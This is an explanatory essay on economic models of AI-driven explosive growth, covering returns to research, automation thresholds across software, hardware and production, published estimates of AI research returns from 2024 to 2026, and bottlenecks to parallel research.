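- Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl suggested in 2019 that people struggle to consider large combinations of ideas. Machines that can do so might face a lower β.
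- Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that the average ability of researchers fell as research expanded. An economy can avoid this by running more copies of its best AI model. Without the decline in ability, they estimate r at about 3/5.

Even an r of 3/5 is below the threshold in this model. The effect could also go the other way if research depends on what people learn by making and using things. Millions of automated researchers, however capable, would then run short of new information from the real world, and research would keep pace with economic output instead of their number.

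### Adding capital to the loop

The calculation for the whole economy has so far left out investment in ordinary machines and buildings, which is an important part of the loop. Higher productivity increases this investment, which raises output again and pays for more automated research.

To include this, suppose that output is

Y = A · K^a,

where a is the share of production that depends on machines and the number of workers is constant. If capital is proportional to output, it is also proportional to A^(1/(1−a)). With a = 0.4, for example, a 10% rise in technology eventually raises both capital and output by about 17%.

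Let fA be the automated share of research, so that a 1% rise in capital increases research effort by fA%. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to

A^(λ·fA/(1−a) − β),

and growth explodes if λ · fA/(1 − a) is greater than β. This resembles Kremer's condition, φ + λ/(1−α) > 1, in which 1 − α was land's share. The denominator in both cases is the share of production that depends on something output cannot buy more of: land in Kremer's model and human labour here.

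Now let α be capital's present share of output (in Kremer's model it was the exponent on labour), and let fY be the fraction of the remaining, human part of production that AI takes over. The share that still depends on people is (1 − α)(1 − fY). With λ = 1, the condition for explosive growth becomes

β · (1 − α) · (1 − fY) < fA.

For the American economy, β is about 3.1 and 1 − α is about 0.6. If people still do all their present work in production, the left side is 1.86. The right side cannot exceed 1, so even fully automated research does not make growth explosive. If AI also does more than 46% of the human part of production, the left side falls below 1 and growth explodes. If AI does only half of research, it has to do more than 73% of the human part of production for growth to explode.

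The next table expresses the same condition as a threshold for φ.

| Automated share of production (fY) | Threshold, half of research automated | Threshold, all research automated |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.17 | −0.67 |
| 25% | −0.11 | −1.22 |
| 50% | −0.67 | −2.33 |
| 75% | −2.33 | −5.67 |

With the American estimate of −2.1, growth is explosive in three of these eight cases: both cases in the last row, and the case where research is fully automated and production is half automated. The outcome is sensitive to r. If Ekerdt and Wu's 3/5 is right for machines, β is 1.67, and fully automating research brings the left side of the condition to exactly 1, the threshold, without any automation of production.

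As fY approaches 100%, the left side approaches zero, so automating any share of research is enough for explosive growth, however quickly ideas become harder to find. Natural resources weaken this result only slightly. Trammell and Korinek put the resource share of output below 5%. With that share at 5% and machines doing everything else, the share of production that output cannot buy would be 0.05 instead of zero, and growth would explode if AI did more than about 16% of research. But resources could limit growth more later if people cannot find substitutes for them.

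### A faulty proof and a shorter one

Aghion and colleagues had already shown that growth can become explosive when only part of production and research is automated. Their condition was correct, but their proof contained an error. Philip Trammell found it and supplied a valid proof. Charles Jones, one of the original paper's three authors, suspected there was a simpler argument and gave the problem to OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro in December 2025. The model produced a short proof, which appears in Jones's *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (2026).

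The proof measures capital by K^(1−a) and technology by A^(1−φ). On these scales, neither variable has diminishing returns to itself. Capital grows because of technology, and technology grows because of capital, so the only remaining question is how strongly each affects the other. The product of the two effects is the loop gain:

1/(1 − a) × fA/β (with λ = 1).

The first factor is the percentage by which a 1% rise in technology eventually raises capital, and the second is the percentage by which a 1% rise in capital eventually raises technology. With a = 0.4, β = 3.1 and fully automated research, they are 1.67 and 0.32, so the loop gain, which is their product, is 0.54. A 10% improvement in technology then leads to further improvements of 5.4%, 2.9%, 1.6% and so on, for a total of about 22% including the initial 10%. When the loop gain is above 1, each round is larger than the last and technology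 becomes infinite at a finite date.

Depreciation does not change the threshold. Capital wears out in proportion to its quantity, but during an explosion investment grows faster than the capital stock and eventually far exceeds the loss.

### Software and hardware together

A model with a single technology level leaves out large differences between fields. Computer chips have a β of about 0.2, which implies an r of 5 if λ is 1, compared with an r of 0.32 for the whole economy. Research on chips and AI software also improves the machines that do the research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) therefore models a network of sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive.

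Start with software, S, and hardware, H. If spending on chips is constant, the size of the AI workforce is proportional to S · H, because better software runs more automated researchers on each chip and better chips do more computation for the same money. Let fS and fH be the automated shares of software and hardware research. A workforce that is 1% larger increases software research effort by fS%, which eventually improves software by rS · fS%. It also improves hardware by rH · fH%. Both improvements enlarge the workforce again, so growth explodes if

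rS · fS + rH · fH > 1.

Growth can become explosive even if neither technology passes the threshold alone. Suppose the software term is 0.7 and the hardware term is 0.5. A 10% larger workforce then improves software by 7% and hardware by 5%, which together enlarge the workforce by about 12%. The next round adds 14%, and each later round adds more.

Forethought, a research organisation, uses the same rule of adding values of r to estimate how likely AI progress is to accelerate once AI does the work. It puts the probability at about 50% for software alone, 65% for chip technology alone and 75% for the two together. Including robots making the chips raises it to 90%. These are rough estimates that leave out regulation and other deliberate limits.

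With more technologies and less regular links between them, the condition needs a matrix. Let the entry m_ij be the percentage by which technology i eventually rises when technology j rises by 1%. Growth is explosive if

ρ(M) > 1,

where ρ(M) is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix M. In words, some mix of improvements comes back larger after passing through the whole network once. In the software and hardware example, both entries in the software row are 0.7 and both in the hardware row are 0.5. An improvement of 7% in software and 5% in hardware returns as 8.4% and 6%, which is 1.2 times as much, so the largest eigenvalue is 1.2. This equals the sum of the two terms because both technologies affect research only through the AI workforce.

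Jones's loop gain is a product rather than a sum because capital and technology in that model act only on each other, so the matrix has zeros on its diagonal. The matrix's largest eigenvalue is the square root of the loop gain, so it exceeds 1 exactly when the loop gain does.

### The rule for four sectors

Davidson and colleagues combine these technological links with an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. The AI workforce now depends on software, hardware and the amount the economy spends on chips, which rises with output. AI can contribute to four activities: research on software, research on hardware, general research and the production of goods. With the calibrated values, growth explodes if

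fS + 5fH + 0.53fA + fY > 1.

Each coefficient is the percentage by which a 1% larger AI workforce enlarges that workforce in the next round if AI does all of the activity. The coefficients for software and hardware are their values of r, 1 and 5 respectively. The coefficient for production is 1 because, if AI does all the work, increasing both that work and capital by 1% yields 1% more output, which pays for 1% more chips.

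General research has an r of 0.32, which applies to technology as a multiplier on all of output. Ordinary capital then amplifies each gain by a factor of 1/0.6, and 0.32/0.6 is 0.53. If AI does no software or hardware research, the rule becomes 0.53fA + fY > 1, which is the earlier condition for the capital loop in another form. (Fully automated general research then requires 47% of production instead of 46%, because of rounding.)

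The thresholds follow directly from the coefficients.

| Where AI takes over work | Left side of the rule | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| All four activities equally | 7.53f | 13% |
| Hardware research only | 5fH | 20% |
| Software research only | fS | 100%, which only reaches the threshold |
| Production only | fY | 100%, which only reaches the threshold |
| General research only | 0.53fA | impossible |

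These shares count only work that AI takes over from people, not the laboratory equipment and factory machines that people already use. The rule also assumes that plentiful AI work on some tasks can partly make up for scarce human work on others.

Long-run growth changes quickly near the threshold. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary by the same four economists in World Commerce Review, calls the effects of automation "highly convex", meaning that each additional automated task has a larger effect than the last. If population grows 1% a year and the same share of tasks is automated in all four activities, the calibrated coefficients imply the following long-run growth rates.

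| Automated share | Long-run growth of output per person |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% a year |
| 5% | 1.3% a year |
| 10% | 4.6% a year |
| 12% | 13% a year |
| 13% | 62% a year |
| Above 13.3% | explosive |

The first five percentage points of automation add 0.8 points to annual growth, and the next five add 3.3. Extrapolating linearly from the first few percent would therefore miss the explosion in growth.

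In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues let AI do all software research and 5% of the work in the other sectors. The left side of the rule is then 1 + 0.25 + 0.03 + 0.05, or 1.33, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. Automating 5% of hardware research contributes the 0.25, about three quarters of the margin above 1. The time is short partly because AI technology was already improving fast at the start of the simulation.

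### How much depends on hardware

Hardware accounts for 5 of the 7.53 in the rule, so its coefficient largely determines the 13% threshold. The estimate comes from the history of Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Trammell and Korinek note that the estimate assumes the chip industry gained nothing from research in other industries. If chip makers benefited from advances in optics or chemistry, for instance, their own research accounts for less of the progress, and r is lower.

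The value of 5 also treats all research spending as a single input. Chan and colleagues point out that this spending pays for equipment as well as researchers, so the return to additional researchers alone is smaller. Forethought reduces 5 to about 3, assuming that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research. It then doubles the figure to 6 because better chips can also train more capable AI models. Finally, it lowers the figure to about 4 because further progress will be harder, and makes an unspecified allowance for the physical limits of present chip designs.

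With a hardware coefficient of 3, the threshold rises from 20% to 33% for hardware alone and from 13% to 18% for all sectors together, still far from full automation. If chips reached a physical limit and the hardware coefficient fell to zero, the threshold for the other three sectors would be 1/2.53, or about 40%.

The software coefficient matters more when AI takes over software research first. Full automation of software research only just reaches the threshold if the coefficient is exactly 1, and existing estimates lie on both sides of 1. Even if software growth became explosive on its own, output growth might not. In the four-sector model, better software raises output only if AI also works in production, general research or hardware research that feeds into them. Aghion and colleagues similarly distinguish between cognitive and physical tasks. An AI system that improves its own cognitive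 abilities without limit has only a modest direct effect on output if the economy still needs physical work that the system cannot speed up, but it could cause an explosion in output indirectly by finding ways to improve physical work.

### Whether research would still pay

The models that predict an explosion let research expand with output. In the creative-destruction models of the early 1990s and their successors, firms do research only if they expect enough profit, and this requirement could stop the acceleration.

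Suppose a new product earns $10 million a year until somebody invents a better one. If that takes five years, the inventor earns $50 million. If automated research shortens the interval to a month, the inventor earns about $830,000, and if replacement were instant, the inventor would earn nothing. Firms would stop investing in research long before that point. Trammell and Korinek observe that many of these models already treat capital as the only input to research, as if machines did all of it, and still do not predict explosive growth.

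Partial automation could even reduce growth. In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues describe innovations that need two steps, one by machines and one by people. Faster machines shorten the time before the next innovation arrives, so the human step is less profitable and firms pay for less of it.

This argument applies to the choices of competing firms, not to what the technology makes possible. A government could pay for the research directly, and a company with no close rivals could keep improving its own products without losing its profits to a successor.

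## Estimates for AI research, 2024–2026

If AI does all the research on its own software, progress accelerates when r, the returns to research, is above 1. For the American economy, r is about one third. Estimates for AI software are higher, mostly between 0.8 and 2, but almost all have ranges that include 1.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Software is more efficient if it reaches the same performance with less computation. According to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. If research effort also grew 2.5-fold a year, efficiency doubled once for every doubling of effort,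 and r is 1. If effort grew only 1.6-fold a year, r is 2. (The calculation uses logarithmic growth rates, in which 2.5-fold growth a year is a rate of about 0.92.)

This works only if growth has been steady. The ratio is below r while efficiency growth is speeding up and above r while it is slowing down. Steady growth is a safer assumption for AI than for a whole economy, because fast-growing research brings growth to its long-run rate sooner. With λ = 1, closing half the gap to that rate takes 69 years if research grows by 1% a year, but about ten months if it grows 2.4-fold a year.

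Deciding what counts as research effort is harder. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the number of staff at leading AI companies but also lists alternatives. Adding the computing power that companies use for experiments, which has grown faster than staff, raises the growth rate of effort to 1.15. Efficiency growth of 0.92 then implies an r of 0.8. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year, which would imply an r of 4.4. The estimate of r depends heavily on whom one counts, as it does for computer chess.

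Cunningham and colleagues recommend weighting the growth of each input by its share of research spending. One input is the computing power companies use to run AI systems as researchers, and there are no public data on it. If AI already does a noticeable part of the work, research effort has grown faster than staff numbers, and estimates based on staff overstate r.

### The published estimates

The oldest estimate in the table comes from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's 2024 study of computer chess. The others, except Tadepalli's, are from 2025. Most of the figures come from Tadepalli's comparison of the estimates.

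| Study | Evidence | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

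The ranges were derived in different ways. Tadepalli based the chess range on a standard error of 0.15, while others partly reflect judgement. Eth and Davidson got their range of 1 to 4 by dividing growth rates in the simple way described above. According to Forethought, they consider 0.5 to 2 reasonable after allowing for limited computing power for experiments. Davidson and Houlden made a similar reduction, but they also raised their estimate because better software can do new things as well as do old things more efficiently.

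Forethought also lists estimates by the research group Epoch AI for other kinds of software: 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for training image classifiers and 3.5 for problem solvers. The spread from 0.8 to 3.5 suggests that r varies a lot between fields. Only Ho and Whitfill's first estimate concerns language models directly and has a range entirely above 1. The three estimates for computer vision are close, at 1.2 to 1.4, but they are weak evidence that r is similar for language models.

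None of the central estimates implies a φ above 1. If λ is 1, an r of 0.83 corresponds to a φ of −0.2, and an r of 1.89 to a φ of 0.47. Like other research, AI research therefore gets harder as it advances.

Small differences in r matter near the threshold. In the four-sector rule of Davidson and colleagues, the coefficient for software research is 1. If it were 1.89, automating 53% of software research alone would be enough for explosive growth, but at 0.83 even automating all of it would not be.

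### Which efficiency gains count

The condition r > 1 assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers. That number depends on how much computation a trained model needs to run, but Chan and colleagues point out that existing estimates of r mostly measure the computation needed to train a model. Nobody knows whether returns to research are similar for training and running a model.

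Estimates of training efficiency also vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues collect several, and the next table shows each one divided by a research growth rate of 0.86, Tadepalli's figure for staff.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.5 |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Initial training, another estimate | 3-fold | 1.3 |
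| All stages of training, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.5 |
| All stages of training, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.7 |

The first two rows differ because some algorithms help large models much more than small ones. This is a problem for estimates of r. Chan and colleagues note that computing power grew quickly throughout the period the data cover, so some of the apparent progress in software may have been possible only because of it. A software explosion with a fixed number of chips would have to happen without that growth in computing power.

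Excluding efficiency gains that depend on scale could greatly lower the estimate of r. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older models with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to the largest models. Tadepalli reports that the team could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. The remaining gain was 2.6-fold over eleven years, or 0.09 a year. With research growing at 0.86 a year, r would be about 0.1.

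Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that such algorithms make an explosion less likely but thinks the effect is small. In his made-up example, a technique improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run and 4-fold in one that uses 100,000 times as much computation. A comparison of 2012 and 2023 software on today's largest computers counts the full 4-fold gain as software progress, but a company that measures progress every few months, while its computing power has barely changed, counts much less of the benefit of scale. Davidson is guessing that companies measure progress this way, and he asks them to publish the data.

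Better training data also account for part of the gain. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of public data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold, and better designs 3.7-fold. If companies get better data partly by spending more on collecting it, an estimate of r that counts only researchers as input will be too high. But the experiments used very little computation by current standards, so the proportions may differ for the largest models.

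### Two conditions instead of one

The usual model of research adds up the work of all researchers, so it implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that, under this model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore divides research into tasks that cannot easily replace one another. People can do all of them, and AI can do a share f. Tadepalli assumes that the number of human researchers and the computing power for running automated ones stay constant. Better software gets more work out of each chip on the tasks AI can already do, and it also raises f. Tadepalli calls the first effect efficiency and the second capability.

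Two ceilings limit how much research gets done. One is the total amount of labour. If AI does the work of three researchers for every human one, research output can be at most four times what the people would produce alone. The other ceiling comes from the tasks that only people can do. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output cannot exceed the output of the people alone multiplied by

1/(1 − f)^(1/(1−σ)),

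where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, this is about 6 if AI can do half of the tasks and about 370 if it can do 90%.

Efficiency gains raise the first ceiling, and capability gains raise the second. If only efficiency improves, human labour becomes the limit, whereas capability gains alone leave a fixed amount of AI labour to cover more and more tasks. Efficiency gains are like population growth for automated researchers. Without them, growth fades for the same reason it does in Jones's model with a constant population.

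Each ceiling has its own r. When cumulative research doubles, the efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles, and the capability returns are the number of times the second ceiling doubles. Growth explodes only if both are above 1, and the lower one determines how fast growth eventually speeds up or slows down. AI never does every task in this model, but an explosion is still possible if the share left to people shrinks fast enough.

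### 0.92 divided by 0.86

For efficiency growth, Tadepalli combines four estimates. The one closest to what the model requires uses the prices of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. After removing the effect of better chips, the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell 3.2-fold a year, a rate of 1.17. Tadepalli gives this estimate half the weight and splits the other half equally among 0.99 for training language models, 0.92 for computer vision and Gundlach and colleagues' 0.09. The weighted average is 0.92.

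For research effort, OpenAI's staff grew at a rate of 0.85 and the staff of AI companies in general at about 0.88, so Tadepalli uses 0.86. The efficiency returns are therefore

0.92/0.86 = 1.07,

with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling needed to keep up the pace. Even if 1.07 were exactly right, the growth rate would eventually rise by only about 5% with each doubling of cumulative research.

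Capability is harder to measure because there is no public list of all AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes half of the time. Since 2023 the time horizon has doubled every 131 days, a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year. About 46% of that growth came from better software and the rest from more computing power for training, which Tadepalli's model holds constant.

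To convert longer tasks into a share of all work, Tadepalli uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. The share left to people then shrinks at a rate of about 1.16 a year. The second condition requires a rate of only (1 − 0.61) × 0.86, or 0.34. The capability returns are the ratio of these two rates, which is 3.45 when calculated from the unrounded values, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

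The 60% figure is based on 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Including all tasks above one hour lowers the figure to about 30% and lowers capability returns to about 1.4. Those returns are still above 1, but the calculation assumes that the pattern continues for research projects that take weeks or months, for which there are no measurements.

### Why 49% is not a probability

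To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so growth explodes | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither improves fast enough | 7% |

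The capability condition held in 85% of the draws and the efficiency condition in 56%. The result is close to one half mainly because the central estimate of the efficiency returns, 1.07, is just above the threshold of 1 and has a wide interval around it. The capability condition then rules out some of the draws that meet the efficiency condition.

The central estimate depends on how Tadepalli weighted the four sources. Equal weights would lower efficiency growth from 0.92 to 0.79 and put the efficiency returns at 0.92, just below the threshold. Using only the price-based estimate would put the returns at 1.36, and the efficiency condition would hold in roughly three quarters of the draws if the spread stayed the same. The evidence doesn't clearly favour one set of weights over another.

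The 49% is the share of draws from distributions chosen to cover the evidence, and every draw assumes that the model is correct. Tadepalli says that this share is not the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, which Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat as a possible limit on software progress. It also leaves out the complete automation of research, and it counts AI with better judgement than any human researcher only as a gain in efficiency. Leaving out computing power makes an explosion look more likely than it is, while the other two simplifications probably make it look less likely.

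The inputs also cover different periods. The staff figure starts in late 2022, the price data run from April 2024 to November 2025, and the other efficiency estimates cover about a decade.

Efficiency is probably the tighter constraint, and this result is more dependable. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the draws. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but it occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency growth exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

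### A reproduction number for research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the same threshold in a way that resembles the study of epidemics. An infection spreads if each case causes more than one new case. Burtsev's "recursive reproduction number" measures whether a small improvement in AI leads to a larger or a smaller improvement in the next generation. It is

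(gain in research productivity × share that gets through)/(increase in difficulty).

Suppose a 1% improvement in AI could make research 0.8% more productive but also makes further progress 0.5% harder. If half of that productivity gain remains after testing, training and deployment, the ratio of gain to added difficulty is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. This is below the threshold of 1, so successive improvements get smaller. If three quarters remains, the ratio is 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and they get larger. A company could therefore cross the threshold without a better model, by reviewing and using AI-written research more efficiently.

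When research effort is proportional to software quality, the gain that gets through is λ and the increase in difficulty is β, so the reproduction number equals r. Burtsev's version adds a delay between an improvement and its effect on later research. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a delay of six months, a small lead can grow by a factor of at most 1.2 every six months, or 1.44 a year, however much a company spends on research.

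The reproduction number can also be above 1 for a group of companies even when it is below 1 for each company. Suppose three companies each have a reproduction number of 0.6 on their own, and each gains 0.25 from an improvement at either of the others. If all three improve together, the number for the group is 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25, or 1.1. Estimates of r from a single company could miss this.

Burtsev simulates the reproduction number using illustrative values rather than estimating it from data. The simulations show that the speed of progress is a poor guide to this number. In a scenario with no feedback, AI reaches an assumed level of general ability after 24 years and a much higher level after 96. With weak feedback, it reaches them after about 21 and 74 years. Progress is faster throughout, even though the reproduction number never exceeds 1 and improvements never become self-amplifying.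 In another scenario, the number rises slightly above 1, which makes improvements self-amplifying, but it falls back before AI reaches the first level.

### How strong the loop is now

An r above 1 has its full effect only when AI does the research. Cunningham and colleagues examine how strong the loop is while people still do much of the research. They multiply r by how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable, and by how much more capable AI becomes when its software gets more efficient. The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1.

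They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The loop would sustain itself only if each additional point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since companies introduced coding agents, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. The loop therefore has about 60% of the strength it needs, so an initial 10% gain in efficiency would grow to about 25% and then stop.

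This is a rough calculation, and the 9% seems to be rising. The calculation is consistent with Tadepalli's 1.07, which describes how growth would behave as people's share of the work shrinks towards zero.

Crossing the threshold might also bring only a temporary burst of growth. Cunningham and colleagues consider software with two necessary parts, of which AI can improve only one. If each part uses half of the computation and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the software as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient. Further improvements to that part then have almost no effect on overall efficiency.

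### A sudden fall in loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released data that seemed to show a sharp acceleration. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which measures how badly they predict unseen text after the first stage of training. Two days later, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which analysed the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. It found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

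Loss depends on computing power and data as well as algorithms, so a faster fall in loss need not mean higher returns to research. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a simple explanation. OpenAI had reportedly failed for two years to train larger models. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated human research at once and use computing power that had since become available. gw does not claim to know that this is true, but argues that any alternative should have to be a better explanation.

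At the new rate, loss falls as much in six months as it did in three and a half years at the old one, so two years of progress at the old rate would not explain the change. But if the failed attempts kept new research out of OpenAI's models, the old rate understates its researchers' progress. The additional computing power could explain the rest.

Loss also misses much of what makes recent models better. After the first stage of training, companies use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss data and pointed out that loss does not depend on this second stage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *At fixed perplexity,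 open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that capability among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss rises 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier.

The capability scores did not jump when loss did. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers hypothesize that this is because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the loss data show only faster progress in one stage of training at one company, not an acceleration of AI as a whole.

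### More inputs or higher returns

Capability scores had accelerated earlier, around the introduction of reasoning models in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that, within the same few months, companies used more reinforcement learning and models used more computation to produce answers. One of four measures showed no acceleration. It allowed models only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on.

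Progress in Anthropic's models sped up in late 2025, after OpenAI's had, and some observers credited coding agents that help with AI research. The forum user nostalgebraist doubts this explanation in a November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running collection of posts. OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, and each roughly doubled its pace. If reinforcement learning explains OpenAI's speedup, which came when agents were still too weak to help much, it could also explain Anthropic's.

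A change of this kind is weak evidence about r. Suppose that research effort has been growing at a rate of 0.86 for a long time and that its growth rate then doubles, with λ = 1. After one year, efficiency grows 1.7 times as fast as before, and eventually twice as fast. These figures are the same whether r is 0.5 or 2, because r determines how fast efficiency grows for a given growth rate of research effort, but not the factor by which it speeds up when that rate doubles. Faster progress is evidence of an r above 1 only if progress keeps accelerating while staff and computing power stay constant. Both are now growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at the leading companies grow two- to threefold a year and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold.

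Evidence that AI helps with research has the same limitation. In METR's *Notes* in July 2026, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had made individual researchers more than twice as productive. He based this on Anthropic's report that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. If that productivity gain happened within one year in which staff also grew 2.4-fold, research effort grew at a rate of at least 1.55 instead of 0.86. For r to be above 1, efficiency would eventually have to grow at more than 1.55 a year, or 4.7-fold. Large productivity gains for researchers therefore raise the efficiency growth needed for r to be above 1.

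OpenAI also tracks the share of research tasks that its agents complete unaided. In Tadepalli's model, this is a measure of capability, and the important quantity is how quickly the share left to people shrinks. If AI goes from completing a quarter of tasks to completing half, the share left to people falls by a third. Such a change would support the capability condition, which already looks likely to hold, but would not reduce the uncertainty about the efficiency condition.

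Companies have much better data on all this than they publish. Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms become more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

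## Bottlenecks and limits to parallel research, 1998–2026

The condition r > 1 assumes that a larger research effort always speeds up progress. But research also needs things that do not multiply along with software, such as physical work, computing power for experiments, and time for one result to feed into the next. If any of these runs short, growth may not become explosive even in an economy that meets the condition.

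### More ideas than anyone can develop

Martin Weitzman's 1998 paper *Recombinant Growth* starts from a process in which researchers make new ideas by combining old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. Each successful combination joins the stock of ideas and can be used in further combinations, so growth looks certain to become explosive. In one of Weitzman's examples, retold in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), Thomas Edison planned to light homes by combining the "electric candle", an early name for the light bulb, with the existing idea of a gas distribution network.

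A hundred ideas form 4,950 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. If 1% of pairs are useful and researchers develop all the useful ones at once, ten times as many ideas produce about a hundred times as many new ones. This corresponds to a φ of about 2, so growth is explosive.

Now suppose 1,000 researchers can each test one pair of ideas a year. They can keep up while there are no more than 45 ideas, which form 990 pairs. With 1,000 ideas, they would need about 500 years to test every pair. They find ten useful ideas a year however long the backlog is, so φ has fallen from 2 to 0.

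In Weitzman's model, the resources for developing ideas come out of the economy's output, so they grow with it. If output is proportional to the number of useful ideas and people spend a fixed share of output on development, the number of new ideas in each period is proportional to the number that already exist. The growth rate is then constant and depends on the share spent. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is our ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones, not the supply of potential ideas.

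AI could ease this limit by ranking molecules or designs before anyone tests them. Bazzichi and colleagues study a different obstacle. In their model, AI helps firms combine ideas from distant fields, which is risky but leads to bigger breakthroughs. It also helps their rivals, so a breakthrough earns money for less time before another replaces it. Beyond a certain level of automation, firms may therefore switch to safer, smaller improvements. Knowledge can still grow faster because these improvements arrive more often, but in some of their simulations its growth slows.

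### When the scarcest task limits output

Most models of bottlenecks depend on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Take an economy with two equally important tasks, one done by machines and one by people. With σ = 0.5, output is

2/(1/M + 1/H),

where M and H are the amounts of the machine task and the human task. The table shows output when H stays at 1 and M rises.

| Amount of the machine task | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
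|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.35 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 1.35 | 2 | unlimited | unlimited |

If σ is 1 or more, enough machine work makes up for any shortage of human work, but if σ is below 1, the amount of human work caps output. With σ = 0.3, output is close to its cap once machine work has risen tenfold.

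Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a general formula for the cap. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of the economy's costs, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

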